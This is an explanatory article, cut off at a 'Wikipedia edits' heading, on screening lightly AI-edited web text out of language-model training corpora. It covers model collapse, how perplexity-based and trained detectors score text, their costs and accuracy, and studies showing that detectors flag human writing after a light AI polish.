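# Filtering lightly AI-edited text from training corpora with detectors and provenance signals

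## What AI-edited text is and why it reaches training corpora

Language models are trained on a corpus, a collection of text that can run to billions of documents and comes mostly from the public web. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of the web's text has been written with the help of earlier language models. Some developers want to keep that text out of their training corpora. They can use detectors, which predict from a document's wording whether a machine wrote it. They can also look for watermarks, which are patterns in the word choice of some models' output, or check records of where a document came from.

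People built detectors and provenance signals mainly to separate text that a person wrote alone from AI-generated text, which a model produced from a prompt. Much writing now falls in between. AI-edited text is text that a person wrote and a language model then changed, and it is "lightly" edited when most of the wording is still the person's. For example, a shop owner who has a chatbot fix the spelling on her website has published lightly edited text. Usually nothing on the page marks the text as AI-edited, and a crawler collects it along with everything else.

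### How a web page becomes training data

Most corpora start from a crawl. The nonprofit Common Crawl has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes each scan as an open archive. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, count 2.74 billion page captures in an average scan. A text extraction program then strips out menus, footers and code and keeps the main text. Across 71 scans from January 2019 to August 2026, only 58% of captures yielded at least 500 characters, or about 80 English words.

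Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies, because the same press release or product description can appear on thousands of sites. Next, a quality filter drops spam, word lists and broken pages, using simple rules (too many symbols, too few full sentences) or a small classifier trained on text that the developer likes. A quality filter cannot replace a screen for machine text because, if anything, it selects for correct grammar and tidy sentences.

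A screen for machine text has to come after extraction, since detectors need clean text, and it makes sense to put it near the end, because detectors are slow. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used, open Pangram, is a classifier with about three billion parameters from the company Pangram Labs. It processed 30.1 pages a second. An average scan holds 1.59 billion pages with enough text, so one copy of the detector would need about 20 months per scan. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, considered only detectors under 200 million parameters because of this running time. Poor extraction also makes the screen less accurate. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms clustered by website, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates as well as to the prose.

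### Model collapse

Much of the interest in such screens goes back to model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 when they trained models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Drayson and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia articles cut into chunks. They then gave the trained model the first half of each chunk and had it write the second half. They used those machine-written halves to train the next model, again starting from the original GPT-2, and repeated the process for nine rounds. At each round they measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which shows how poorly a model predicts the text (lower is better). Perplexity rose from 29 to between 45 and 59 with the methods that pick words partly at random. For SmolLM2, a newer small model, it rose from 13.4 to only 14.8 with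 plain random sampling but to 23.7 with a setting that favors likelier words, so the damage depends a good deal on how the text was generated.

Rare content disappears first in model collapse. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, illustrate this with a die. In ten rolls, there is about one chance in six that no 2 comes up, and a die reweighted to match those rolls would never produce a 2 again. A corpus is also a finite sample, so if one round of training misses an uncommon fact or phrase, the next round cannot recover it. Models also fit their data imperfectly and give some weight to strings that nobody would write, which the next model then learns. Collapse is avoidable. In the earlier studies that Drayson and colleagues review, the damage shrank or disappeared when each round contained enough human text, or when researchers kept the original human data and added to it. But developers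 can guarantee a supply of human text only if they know which text is human, and text on the web isn't labeled, so its origin became a practical problem. The laboratory setup of repeated training is harsher than real training, and Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, treat it as an open question whether collapse also occurs when many different models add text to the same web.

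### From corrected to rewritten

The collapse experiments used text that models had generated. Editing is a matter of degree, as one invented sentence shows:

| Version | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Untouched | We was late for the ferry so we seen the storm come in from the dock. |
| Grammar corrected | We were late for the ferry, so we saw the storm come in from the dock. |
| Polished | We were running late for the ferry, so we watched the storm roll in from the dock. |
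| Rewritten | Having missed the ferry, we stood on the dock and watched the storm sweep across the harbor. |

Correcting the grammar changes two of the writer's sixteen words and adds a comma. The polished version keeps thirteen of the sixteen, but the model chose "watched" and "roll", which no rule of grammar required. The rewritten version has a new structure, adds a harbor that the writer never mentioned, and changes "late" to "missed". There is no natural boundary between light editing and rewriting, but grammar correction and this much polish count as light editing, while the rewrite does not, even though it keeps the writer's scene.

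A user's instruction poorly predicts how much a model will change the text. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 human texts and asked five models to polish each one at four levels, from "extremely minor" to "major". In one example, GPT-4o was asked for an extremely minor polish of a chatty personal post, and it added commas, capitalized "wednesday" and marked the film titles. Other models made larger changes. Saha and Feizi discarded any polished text whose meaning had drifted too far from the original by an automatic similarity measure. They kept 1,152 of a possible 1,200 versions from GPT-4o, but only 744 from the older Llama 2 7B.

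Mixed text also differs in whether the human and AI parts can be separated, even in principle. In segmented mixed text, each passage has one author, as when a person writes the opening paragraph of a blog post and a model writes the next. A filter that found the boundary could cut the model's paragraph and keep the rest. In blended mixed text, the person and the model both contribute to the same sentences. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), a paper that introduces a model for estimating how heavily AI has edited a text, calls the segmented kind "heterogeneous" and the blended kind "homogeneous". Its example of blending is an AI paraphrase of a paragraph written by a person. Even if the model replaces every word with a synonym, the ideas and their order came from the person, so labeling each word "human" or "machine" misdescribes the result.

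Light editing nearly always produces blended text. Someone with both drafts of the ferry sentence could list every change, but a crawler collects only the published draft. A filter therefore can't remove just the AI's changes from a lightly edited page and has to treat the page as a whole.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Most of the detectors that a corpus builder might use are document-level detectors: each reads a whole text and returns one score for how likely it is to be machine-written. The score turns into a decision only when someone picks a threshold, the score above which they treat a document as machine-written. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 documents of each kind and gets these invented counts:

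| Documents tested | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 wholly human | 10 | 990 |
| 1,000 lightly AI-edited | 300 | 700 |
| 1,000 AI-generated | 900 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of wholly human documents that the detector flags, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The flag rate is the share flagged in any group of documents, here 30% for the edited texts and 90% for the generated ones. Researchers call the flag rate "sensitivity" when it is measured on text that the detector is supposed to catch. A higher threshold would lower the counts in the "Flagged" column.

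People disagree about whether flagging those 300 edited texts was a mistake. Saha and Feizi treat flags on minimally polished text as false positives. Visokay and colleagues set out to find text that models had generated or revised, so for them the same flag is correct. The term "flag rate" doesn't imply either view. Whether such flags count as errors can matter a lot. GLTR, an early detector that Saha and Feizi tested, flagged 6.83% of their untouched human texts and 40.87% of the same kind of texts after GPT-4o had given them an extremely minor polish.

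Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing yields 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Visokay and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.939 for open Pangram on RAID, a benchmark of human and AI-generated text. An AUROC measured on wholly human and wholly generated text does not measure performance on the edited row of the table.

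A false positive rate measured on a benchmark also does not carry over to the web. Visokay and colleagues set open Pangram's English threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online could have been AI-written, and it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language.

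### How much of it is out there

Requests for editing are common. Thai and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI study, led by Chatterji, of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About two-thirds of the writing-related messages asked for changes to text the user had supplied, such as editing, critique or translation, rather than new text. Writing is only one use of a chatbot, though, so these requests are a smaller share of all messages. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) sorts students' ChatGPT messages into five categories, and the smallest is requests to reword, polish or translate the student's own text. Chat logs also leave out editing inside tools such as Grammarly and don't show which texts people went on to publish.

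Visokay and colleagues give the most careful estimate so far for the web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected the detectors' counts for missed texts and false alarms. They estimate that about 24% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share varied widely between sites, which matters when choosing sources for a corpus. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, and it was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked. It was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The non-English figure is less certain because open Pangram caught only 36% of the machine text in the non-English benchmark, so the estimate depends mostly on the correction.

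*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, put the figure at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. That is less than a third of the 32.8% found for the following month, even though both studies used the same archive and the same open Pangram model.

Some of the gap must come from the method. Pew's 10% is the raw share of flagged pages, with no correction for pages the detector missed. But missed pages could explain the whole gap only if Pew's setting caught fewer than three in ten of the pages that AI had touched. That would be well below the 72% of generated English text that open Pangram caught on RAID at Visokay and colleagues' threshold. The threshold probably contributes too. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, a page counted if it scored 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully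 AI-generated). That setting flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study. This suggests a stricter cutoff, and because the score is meant to rise with the amount of AI editing, a stricter cutoff loses lightly edited pages first. The studies also prepared their text differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out short pages. How much each difference contributes is unclear.

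The share is higher among newly published pages, since much of the web predates ChatGPT. In Pew's July 2026 sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI, though only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Using the Internet Archive, Dolezal and colleagues also found a share of roughly 35% among websites newly published by mid-2025. The share was lower in edited newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles from summer 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated.

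All of these headline numbers count some edited text as generated, and how much depends on the detector. Visokay and colleagues compared open Pangram with Binoculars, a detector that relies on how predictable the wording is. On fully generated English text from RAID, each caught about 72%. On essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a language model, open Pangram flagged 94.2% and Binoculars 34.1%. Models had produced most of the words in the typical text of that set, so this was far from light editing. Two teams could run these detectors on the same crawl and both report "the share of AI text" while measuring different things. Saha and Feizi criticize a widely reported claim that AI had written more than 40% of posts on the blogging site Medium for not accounting for human writing polished with AI.

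### Remove, keep or label

If the 32.8% estimate is right, a filter that perfectly detected any AI involvement would remove about a third of recent English-only pages. Nobody knows how many of those pages were written by people who used AI only to fix their grammar.

In a lightly edited page, the facts, the opinions and most of the words are still a person's, and those are what developers want human text for. A developer who wants varied text might still exclude both AI-generated and AI-edited pages. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted websites were more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were, by 33% on their similarity measure. But that figure combines generated and edited pages, so it doesn't show that light editing, such as correcting commas, makes a page more similar to others.

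A developer can also keep the page and store the detector's score with it, so that a later training run can use the page less often or leave it out. Drayson and colleagues do something similar with generated text, using the detector's confidence to decide which documents to resample for training. Storing the scores lets the developer postpone the decision, but every document then carries an unreliable score.

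Before building a filter, a developer has to decide whether to remove, keep or label pages that a person wrote and a model tidied up. A threshold that works well for removing generated text may be far too lax for a developer who also wants to remove edited text, and the 300 flagged documents in the table are either successes or errors depending on what the developer wanted to remove.

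## How document-level detectors score a text

A document-level detector scores a text in one of two ways. A statistical detector runs the text through an existing language model and measures how predictable the wording is. Researchers call this approach "zero-shot" because it needs no examples of machine text. A trained classifier learns to tell human text from machine text using many labeled examples of each.

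### Perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it gives a probability to each token that could come next. A detector can therefore take a finished page and look up how probable the model made the token that actually follows. Suppose a page contains the sentence "The ferry was late so we waited outside", and a model gave the last five words these invented probabilities:

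| Token | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| late | 0.5 | 1 |
| so | 0.25 | 2 |
| we | 0.5 | 1 |
| waited | 0.125 | 3 |
| outside | 0.25 | 2 |

The surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, so it rises by one bit each time the probability halves. The five tokens add up to 9 bits, or 1.8 bits a token. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, and 2^1.8 is about 3.5. The model predicted these words about as well as if it had been choosing between three or four equally likely tokens each time. (Most papers use natural logarithms, which change the average but not the perplexity.)

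Language models generate text by picking tokens to which they assign high probability, so their text tends to have low perplexity. People choose words for what they want to say and use improbable ones more often. The simplest statistical detector flags every text whose perplexity is below some threshold. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an average AUROC of 0.83 for the equivalent test on news articles from five models.

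Perplexity also depends on the subject, which misleads a detector this simple. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the "capybara problem" in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A capybara studying black holes is no surprise to a reader who knows the request, but a detector has only the answer, and their scoring model gave it a perplexity well above the average for human text. Better detectors therefore compare a text's perplexity with an estimate of what it should be for that text.

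### Probability curvature

DetectGPT makes the comparison with slightly altered copies of the passage. The program blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and a gap-filling model called T5 supplies replacements. After making about 100 copies this way, the program computes

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where p(x) is the probability that the scoring model gives the whole passage and x̃ stands for the altered copies. It then divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' log probabilities and flags the passage if the result is above a threshold.

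The reasoning is that a model's output already consists of tokens that the model rates highly, so almost any change makes the passage less probable, and d is large. A person's wording has no such relation to the model. Changes may raise or lower its probability, and d tends toward zero. The word "curvature" comes from picturing log probability as the height of a landscape where neighboring points are texts with nearly the same meaning. Machine text tends to sit near hilltops, and Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates how sharply the ground curves downward around a passage. (Formally, d is proportional to the negative trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.)

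On the same news articles, DetectGPT raised the average AUROC from 0.83 to 0.97. But that test scored the articles with the model that generated them, and a corpus builder doesn't know who or what wrote a page. The method is also slow because the scoring model has to process every altered copy.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed most of that cost. Their detector leaves the passage as it is and, at each position, draws alternatives to the single token that stands there. The preceding words never change, so one pass through the scoring model gives all the probabilities. The score is

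curvature = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability across the sampled alternatives. Machine text typically scores around 3 and human text close to 0.

If one model both draws and scores the alternatives, the numerator of that fraction is the surprise expected from the model's own probabilities minus the surprise of the actual words. Suppose the probabilities in the ferry example implied an average of 2.4 bits per token. The actual average was 1.8, so the words were more predictable than the model's typical choices, which suggests that a machine wrote them.

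In a speed test on one graphics processor, DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds and Fast-DetectGPT took 233. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both methods had to score using other models, DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.72 and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.93.

### Binoculars

Binoculars also compares actual with expected surprise, but it divides instead of subtracting and uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. The score is

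B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The numerator is the text's average surprise, as in the ferry table. To compute the denominator, the detector takes every token that could have come next at each position and weights its surprise under one model by its probability under the other. It adds up these weighted values at each position, then averages the sums over the text. The formula is −(1/L) Σ p₁ · log p₂, summed over the vocabulary and all L positions.

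If the denominator for the ferry example were 2.4 bits, B would be 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75. Human text averages about 1, and Binoculars flags text as machine-generated when B is below the standard threshold of 0.901, so it would flag this example. It correctly flagged the capybara passage, which scored 0.73, while DetectGPT misclassified that passage as human-written.

Text that appears many times on the web is easy for a language model to predict, so a detector may flag it even when a person wrote it. Binoculars scores the US Constitution at 0.76, and it flagged three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. They say this may be undesirable when filtering training data. Random strings of tokens score about 1.35, which is "more human" than human writing, so a statistical detector can't replace the quality filter that removes broken pages.

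### Trained classifiers

To build a trained classifier, a developer collects human documents, preferably from before ChatGPT, and has language models write machine counterparts. The classifier usually starts as an existing model. Some developers use an encoder such as RoBERTa, which converts a text into a list of numbers. Others adapt a text-generating model. Open Pangram, for example, is a retrained Llama-3.2-3B. In a standard two-class detector, a final layer combines the numbers representing the text into one raw score, and a logistic function converts that score to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 2 becomes 0.88. During training, an algorithm compares each output with the label, 0 for human and 1 for machine, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

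An output of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that a machine wrote the text only if the detector is calibrated, that is, if about 90% of the texts with that score are machine-written. A detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and machine texts will overstate the chance on a collection that is mostly human.

Researchers often skip the probability and set the threshold from the scores of human-written text. For example, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) sets it at the 99th percentile of scores for human-written abstracts, so 1% of them score above it. The share of human texts flagged can change when the same threshold is applied to other text. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), eight detectors with thresholds that flagged at most 5% of human texts on one benchmark flagged between 3.87% and 30.20%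 on another.

The choice of training examples probably matters more than the choice of model. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram Labs chose its examples. The company started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. If the machine texts differed from these in topic or length, the classifier could learn those differences instead of style. To prevent this, the company wrote "mirror prompts" based on the human documents. For an 80-word, two-star restaurant review, it would prompt a model to write a two-star review of the same restaurant in about 80 words. It also removed phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay" from the machine texts, because they would have made the task too easy.

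Adding more random pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 examples per type of text, because the classifier could already tell the human and AI text apart in most pairs. Emi and Spero then ran the classifier over the rest of the human pool and collected the documents it wrongly flagged as AI-written. They generated an AI counterpart, or mirror, for each of these "hard negatives". They then added both to the training set and retrained the classifier, repeating these steps until it stopped improving. They report that the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and on Wikipedia articles from 5.34% to 0.05%.

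These are the company's own figures, measured on documents held out from the same pool as the training data, so they apply to text much like that data. The exception is email, which Emi and Spero kept out of training, but the report gives its false positive rate as 0.8% in one place and 0.00% in another.

A general-purpose model can now score a text without being trained as a detector. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models one document at a time and asked what share of the prose AI had produced. They counted an answer of 0.5 or more as AI. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of human or AI writing with human or AI ideas, rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

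### Cost and length

A filter for a training corpus has to score millions of documents at least, so price rules out some of these methods. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an audit of four detectors, recorded what the commercial ones charged per passage. The table scales those prices, and other published prices and running times, to a million documents:

| Detector | Time or price per million documents | Based on |
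| --- | --- | --- |
| DetectGPT, one graphics processor | about 6 months | Bao and colleagues |
| Fast-DetectGPT, one graphics processor | about 13 hours | Bao and colleagues |
| Open Pangram, one copy | about 9 hours | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pangram, paid service, 2025 | $22,700 | Jabarian and Imas |
| GPTZero, paid service, 2025 | $56,900 | Jabarian and Imas |
| Pangram 4.1, paid service, 2026 | $376,000 | Desai and colleagues |
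| GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted, 2026 | $27,000 | Desai and colleagues |

The first two rows assume that each of Bao and colleagues' five timing runs covered 500 human and 500 generated articles, as their setup suggests. Document length explains only a small part of the gap between the two Pangram prices, because Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words, less than twice the average across Jabarian and Imas's genres. Either the price per word went up, or the papers used different price plans.

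Open Pangram would cost under $20 per million pages if the processor rented for $2 an hour. Running GPT-6.1 Sol on the 1.59 billion usable pages in an average Common Crawl scan would cost about $43 million, if those pages were as long as the test documents. At that price, only detectors that developers can run themselves are practical for a whole crawl.

Short texts are difficult for statistical detectors because an average over a few tokens is noisy. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested three of these detectors on texts of 10 to 200 tokens, and none caught 80% of the machine text at any length. With a threshold set on 200-token texts to flag 5% of human writing, Binoculars flagged 29% of 10-token human texts. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the rate back to 5% on average, but it doesn't add the evidence that short texts lack. Trained classifiers need less text. Jabarian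 and Imas found that on passages under 50 words, Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of human passages in any genre and missed few machine-written ones, except in a very small group of news items.

### Languages, new models and unfamiliar subjects

A statistical detector's accuracy depends on how well its scoring model handles the language. Binoculars scores text with Falcon, which is weak in languages that are rare on the web. In those languages, Binoculars seldom flags human text but also misses most machine text. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught only 15.1% of the machine text in their non-English benchmark, and they decided that running it on non-English pages was not worth the computing time. Open Pangram did better on non-English text, but still poorly, at 36%. By contrast, Emi and Spero report accuracies between 98.1% and 99.95% for the commercial Pangram in seven non-English languages,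 on machine text they generated themselves.

Statistical detectors have an advantage in principle on text from new language models, because they aren't trained to recognize the output of particular models. Binoculars detected about 90% of a set of GPT-4 texts without any training on GPT-4 output. Trained classifiers can also generalize to new models. Emi and Spero report detecting more than 99.6% of the text from each of seven models that were not in the training data, at a 1% false positive rate. Such generalization is hard for outsiders to check because commercial detectors change without notice, and nobody outside the company knows whether the current version was trained on output from the model being tested.

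The evidence on unfamiliar subjects is more contradictory. Bao and colleagues write that zero-shot detectors are immune to a change of domain. In *WaveDetect* (2026), the trained detectors RoBERTa and RADAR fell to an average AUROC of about 0.42 on new subjects, which is worse than guessing. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector, did better on average but dropped sharply on legal text. One explanation, from *DivScore* (2025), is that specialized medical or legal writing is unfamiliar to a general-purpose scoring model whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the gap between human and machine scores shrinks.

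*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for RoBERTa. Every kind of detector lost between 5 and 30 points of AUROC when trained on one corpus and tested on another, but RoBERTa did best, with an AUROC of 0.966 in one direction. Both results can be right, because RoBERTa is only a starting model and what it learns depends on the training set. A developer should test the actual detector on the kinds of pages in the corpus, and in more than one setting. On Chinese text, *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) found that statistical detectors had trouble with the same kinds of text throughout, while the kinds that trained classifiers had trouble with changed with the mix of human and AI writing.

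### Accuracy on unmixed text

Commercial detectors are now very accurate on documents that are wholly human or wholly generated. These are the best recent tests by outsiders, except that one of Desai's coauthors works at Pangram Labs:

| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | Generated texts caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | Pangram | 0.00% | 97.3–98.7% |
| | GPTZero | 0.71% | 97.1–99.8% |
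| | Originality.ai | 0.11% | 62.7–97.3% |
| | RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 95.0% | 98.2–99.5% |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 versions | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 100% |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 99.3% |
| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (3.8%) | 99.7% |
| Desai and colleagues, 2026 | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon, prompted | 1 of 9,687 (0.01%) | 97% |

Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from product reviews to novels, and had four models write matching texts. Each range in the table covers the results for the four models at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Their paper also reports better results for Pangram, with almost no misses, but those use thresholds tuned on the test passages. The RoBERTa detector flagged nearly everything, so its high catch rate is misleading without its false positive rate.

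Epoch AI, a research institute, took 500-word passages by 99 established authors and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write on similar topics from short prompts. In a second test, the models read five passages by an author and then imitated that author's style. The detector Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero missed 11% and Originality.ai missed 18%. Each missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. Detectors can therefore miss text written entirely by a model when the prompt steers it away from the model's usual style.

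A detector that flags no human texts in a test can still have a false positive rate above zero. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, the upper limit is about 0.6%, or 6,000 wrongly flagged pages per million human-written ones. The 9,687 texts in the last test give a much tighter limit, but Desai and colleagues left out non-English text and messy web data, such as spam that looked machine-translated, and a crawl contains plenty of both.

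Vendors' own figures tend to be higher and less specific. Pangram claims to detect AI content with 99.98% accuracy, according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*. ProseLens is a newer trained classifier, and its developers report in *IdeaLens* (2026) that it caught 98.9% of generated text and flagged 0.7% of human text.

The detectors that need little enough compute to run on a crawl did worse in outside tests. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT text at a false positive rate of 0.01%. When Visokay and colleagues tested Binoculars and open Pangram on the broader RAID benchmark, each caught only about 72% of the AI text.

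### One of two classes

All of these accuracy figures are based on classing each document as either human-written or machine-written. Statistical detectors make this two-way split by averaging over the whole text and comparing the result with one threshold. Standard trained classifiers learn it from examples labeled 0 or 1, so an output of 0.5 means that the classifier rates the two classes as equally likely, not that a machine wrote half the text.

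Some products add a "mixed" label, but they also apply it to human text they are unsure about. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labeled an essay "AI", but they flagged many more when "mixed" also counted as a flag. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted its less confident verdicts.

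Benchmarks also have to decide how to label edited text. Desai and colleagues count a human text as AI prose after any AI edit, even one that changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so they did not score Pangram on such texts.

Outside the benchmarks, detectors agree less. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero labeled 108 of the 500 "AI" articles as human. Articles that people and models wrote together are a plausible cause, though nobody knows the true origin of those 108. Open Pangram's makers designed its score to rise with the amount of AI editing, but a developer who applies a single threshold to that score still sorts texts into only two classes.

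## Why detectors misjudge human text that AI has lightly edited

Detectors sort texts into only two classes, so they flag some lightly edited pages and pass others. The number they flag varies widely with the detector and the model that did the editing.

### Polishing 300 human texts

Saha and Feizi built a dataset called APT-Eval by having language models polish 300 human texts. The originals were written before language models were widely used, and include 50 each of blog posts, emails, news stories, game reviews, paper abstracts and talks. The five polishing models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and three versions of Llama. Besides requesting the four degrees of polish, Saha and Feizi told the models to edit a set percentage of the words, at seven levels from 1% to 75%. The dataset has 14,713 texts, including the originals. Saha and Feizi tested 12 detectors: four trained classifiers, five statistical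 detectors and three commercial products.

GLTR, which looks at how highly a language model ranks each word, flagged about 41% of texts after GPT-4o's extremely minor polish. All the other detectors also flagged more of the minimally polished texts than of the originals. The rates were higher still when Llama 2 7B, the oldest of the five models, did the polishing:

| Detector | Originals flagged | Flagged after an extremely minor polish by Llama 2 |
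| --- | --- | --- |
| GLTR | 6.83% | 52.31% |
| ZeroGPT | 3.67% | 32.31% |
| Pangram | 0% | 42.56% |
| GPTZero | 7.5% | 64.71% |

Heavier polishing often made little difference to how many texts the detectors flagged. A RoBERTa classifier flagged 47.69% of texts after a minor polish and 51.98% after a major one. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 6% of the originals, 10.07% of the texts with 1% of words edited and 9.59% of those with 75% edited. A developer who used Fast-DetectGPT to remove edited texts would miss about nine in ten of them, while one who wanted to keep edited texts and used GLTR would lose about four in ten.

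The kind of text mattered too. Averaged over the detectors, 33% to 56% of the talks scored above the threshold after an extremely minor polish, depending on which model polished them. For paper abstracts, the range was 16% to 31%.

### What the models actually changed

These results are about light editing only if the models edited lightly, and they didn't always do so. Saha and Feizi report the average edit distance between each original and its polished version, which is roughly the share of the text that changed:

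| Instruction | Changed by GPT-4o | Changed by Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely minor polish | 15% | 6% |
| Minor polish | 35% | 21% |
| Major polish | 65% | 77% |
| Edit 1% of words | 2% | 2% |
| Edit 10% of words | 16% | 7% |
| Edit 75% of words | 38% | 49% |

GPT-4o's "minor" polish changed about a third of the text, which is a lot for light editing, so the results for extremely minor polish and 1% edits are safer to use. Neither model came near changing 75% of the text, so Fast-DetectGPT's flat results cover a narrower range than the labels suggest. Still, a detector sensitive to the amount of editing should have responded to an increase from 2% to 38%.

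Saha and Feizi also found that detectors flagged text polished by Llama 2 more often than text polished by newer models. They suggest that newer models write more like people, but Llama 2 may instead have changed the text more. The paper's tables don't show whether it did, because they give edit distances only for the two models above. Only 196 of Llama 2's 300 extremely minor versions stayed close enough to the original meaning to remain in the dataset.

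For each commercial detector, Saha and Feizi picked the threshold that best separated the 300 originals from 300 AI-generated texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, these thresholds were 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero. A text with a Pangram score of 0.02 therefore counted as flagged, though it would pass at the usual threshold of 0.5. The 42.56% in the table means that a small polish raised many scores above the low threshold, not that Pangram would normally label those texts AI-generated. The low threshold wasn't unreasonable, since Pangram flagged none of the originals. Its overall accuracy of 87.5% implies that it still missed a quarter of the AI-generated texts.

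### Arabic articles

*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier. Ten models polished each article at four levels, with instructions to change 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of it. The resulting dataset, Ar-APT, has 16,400 texts.

The best commercial detector that Almohaimeed and colleagues tested, Originality.ai, labeled 92% of the untouched articles as human, but only 12% of those that Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished at the 10% level. They also tested general-purpose language models as detectors by asking them to answer "AI" or "Human". The most accurate, Claude 4 Sonnet, labeled 83.51% of untouched articles as human, and 57.63% of those that Llama 3 70B had polished at the 10% level. GPT-4o labeled at least 95% of articles at that level as human,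 whichever model had polished them. But it caught only 15.5% of fully AI-generated articles, so its apparent tolerance of light editing may only mean that it rarely flags anything.

The polishing models mostly ignored the 10% instruction here as well. The paper gives the share of distinct words that each pair of versions had in common. If a model swapped words one for one, that share implies roughly how many words it replaced:

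| Polishing model, told to change 10% | Words replaced (estimate) | Flagged by Originality.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untouched) | 0% | 8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 77% |
| Llama 4 17B | 21% | 29% |
| Mistral | 21% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 | 38% | 88% |

Only Claude's edits stayed within the instruction, and they hardly raised the flag rate. So the drop from 92% to 12% comes from texts that changed by a fifth or more. But the amount of editing doesn't fully explain the flag rates, because Mistral and Llama 4 replaced about the same share of words but their rates differ by 59 percentage points. Almohaimeed and colleagues suspect that Originality.ai trained on output from some models and not others. Claude's results at the 75% level fit that idea, since it replaced nearly half the words and Originality.ai flagged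 only 29% of the articles.

These figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Almohaimeed and colleagues entered only 100 of the 400 articles into the commercial detectors, by hand. They report identical Originality.ai results at the 10% and 25% levels for each of the ten polishing models, which is very unlikely if they scored the two sets of texts separately.

### Wikipedia edits

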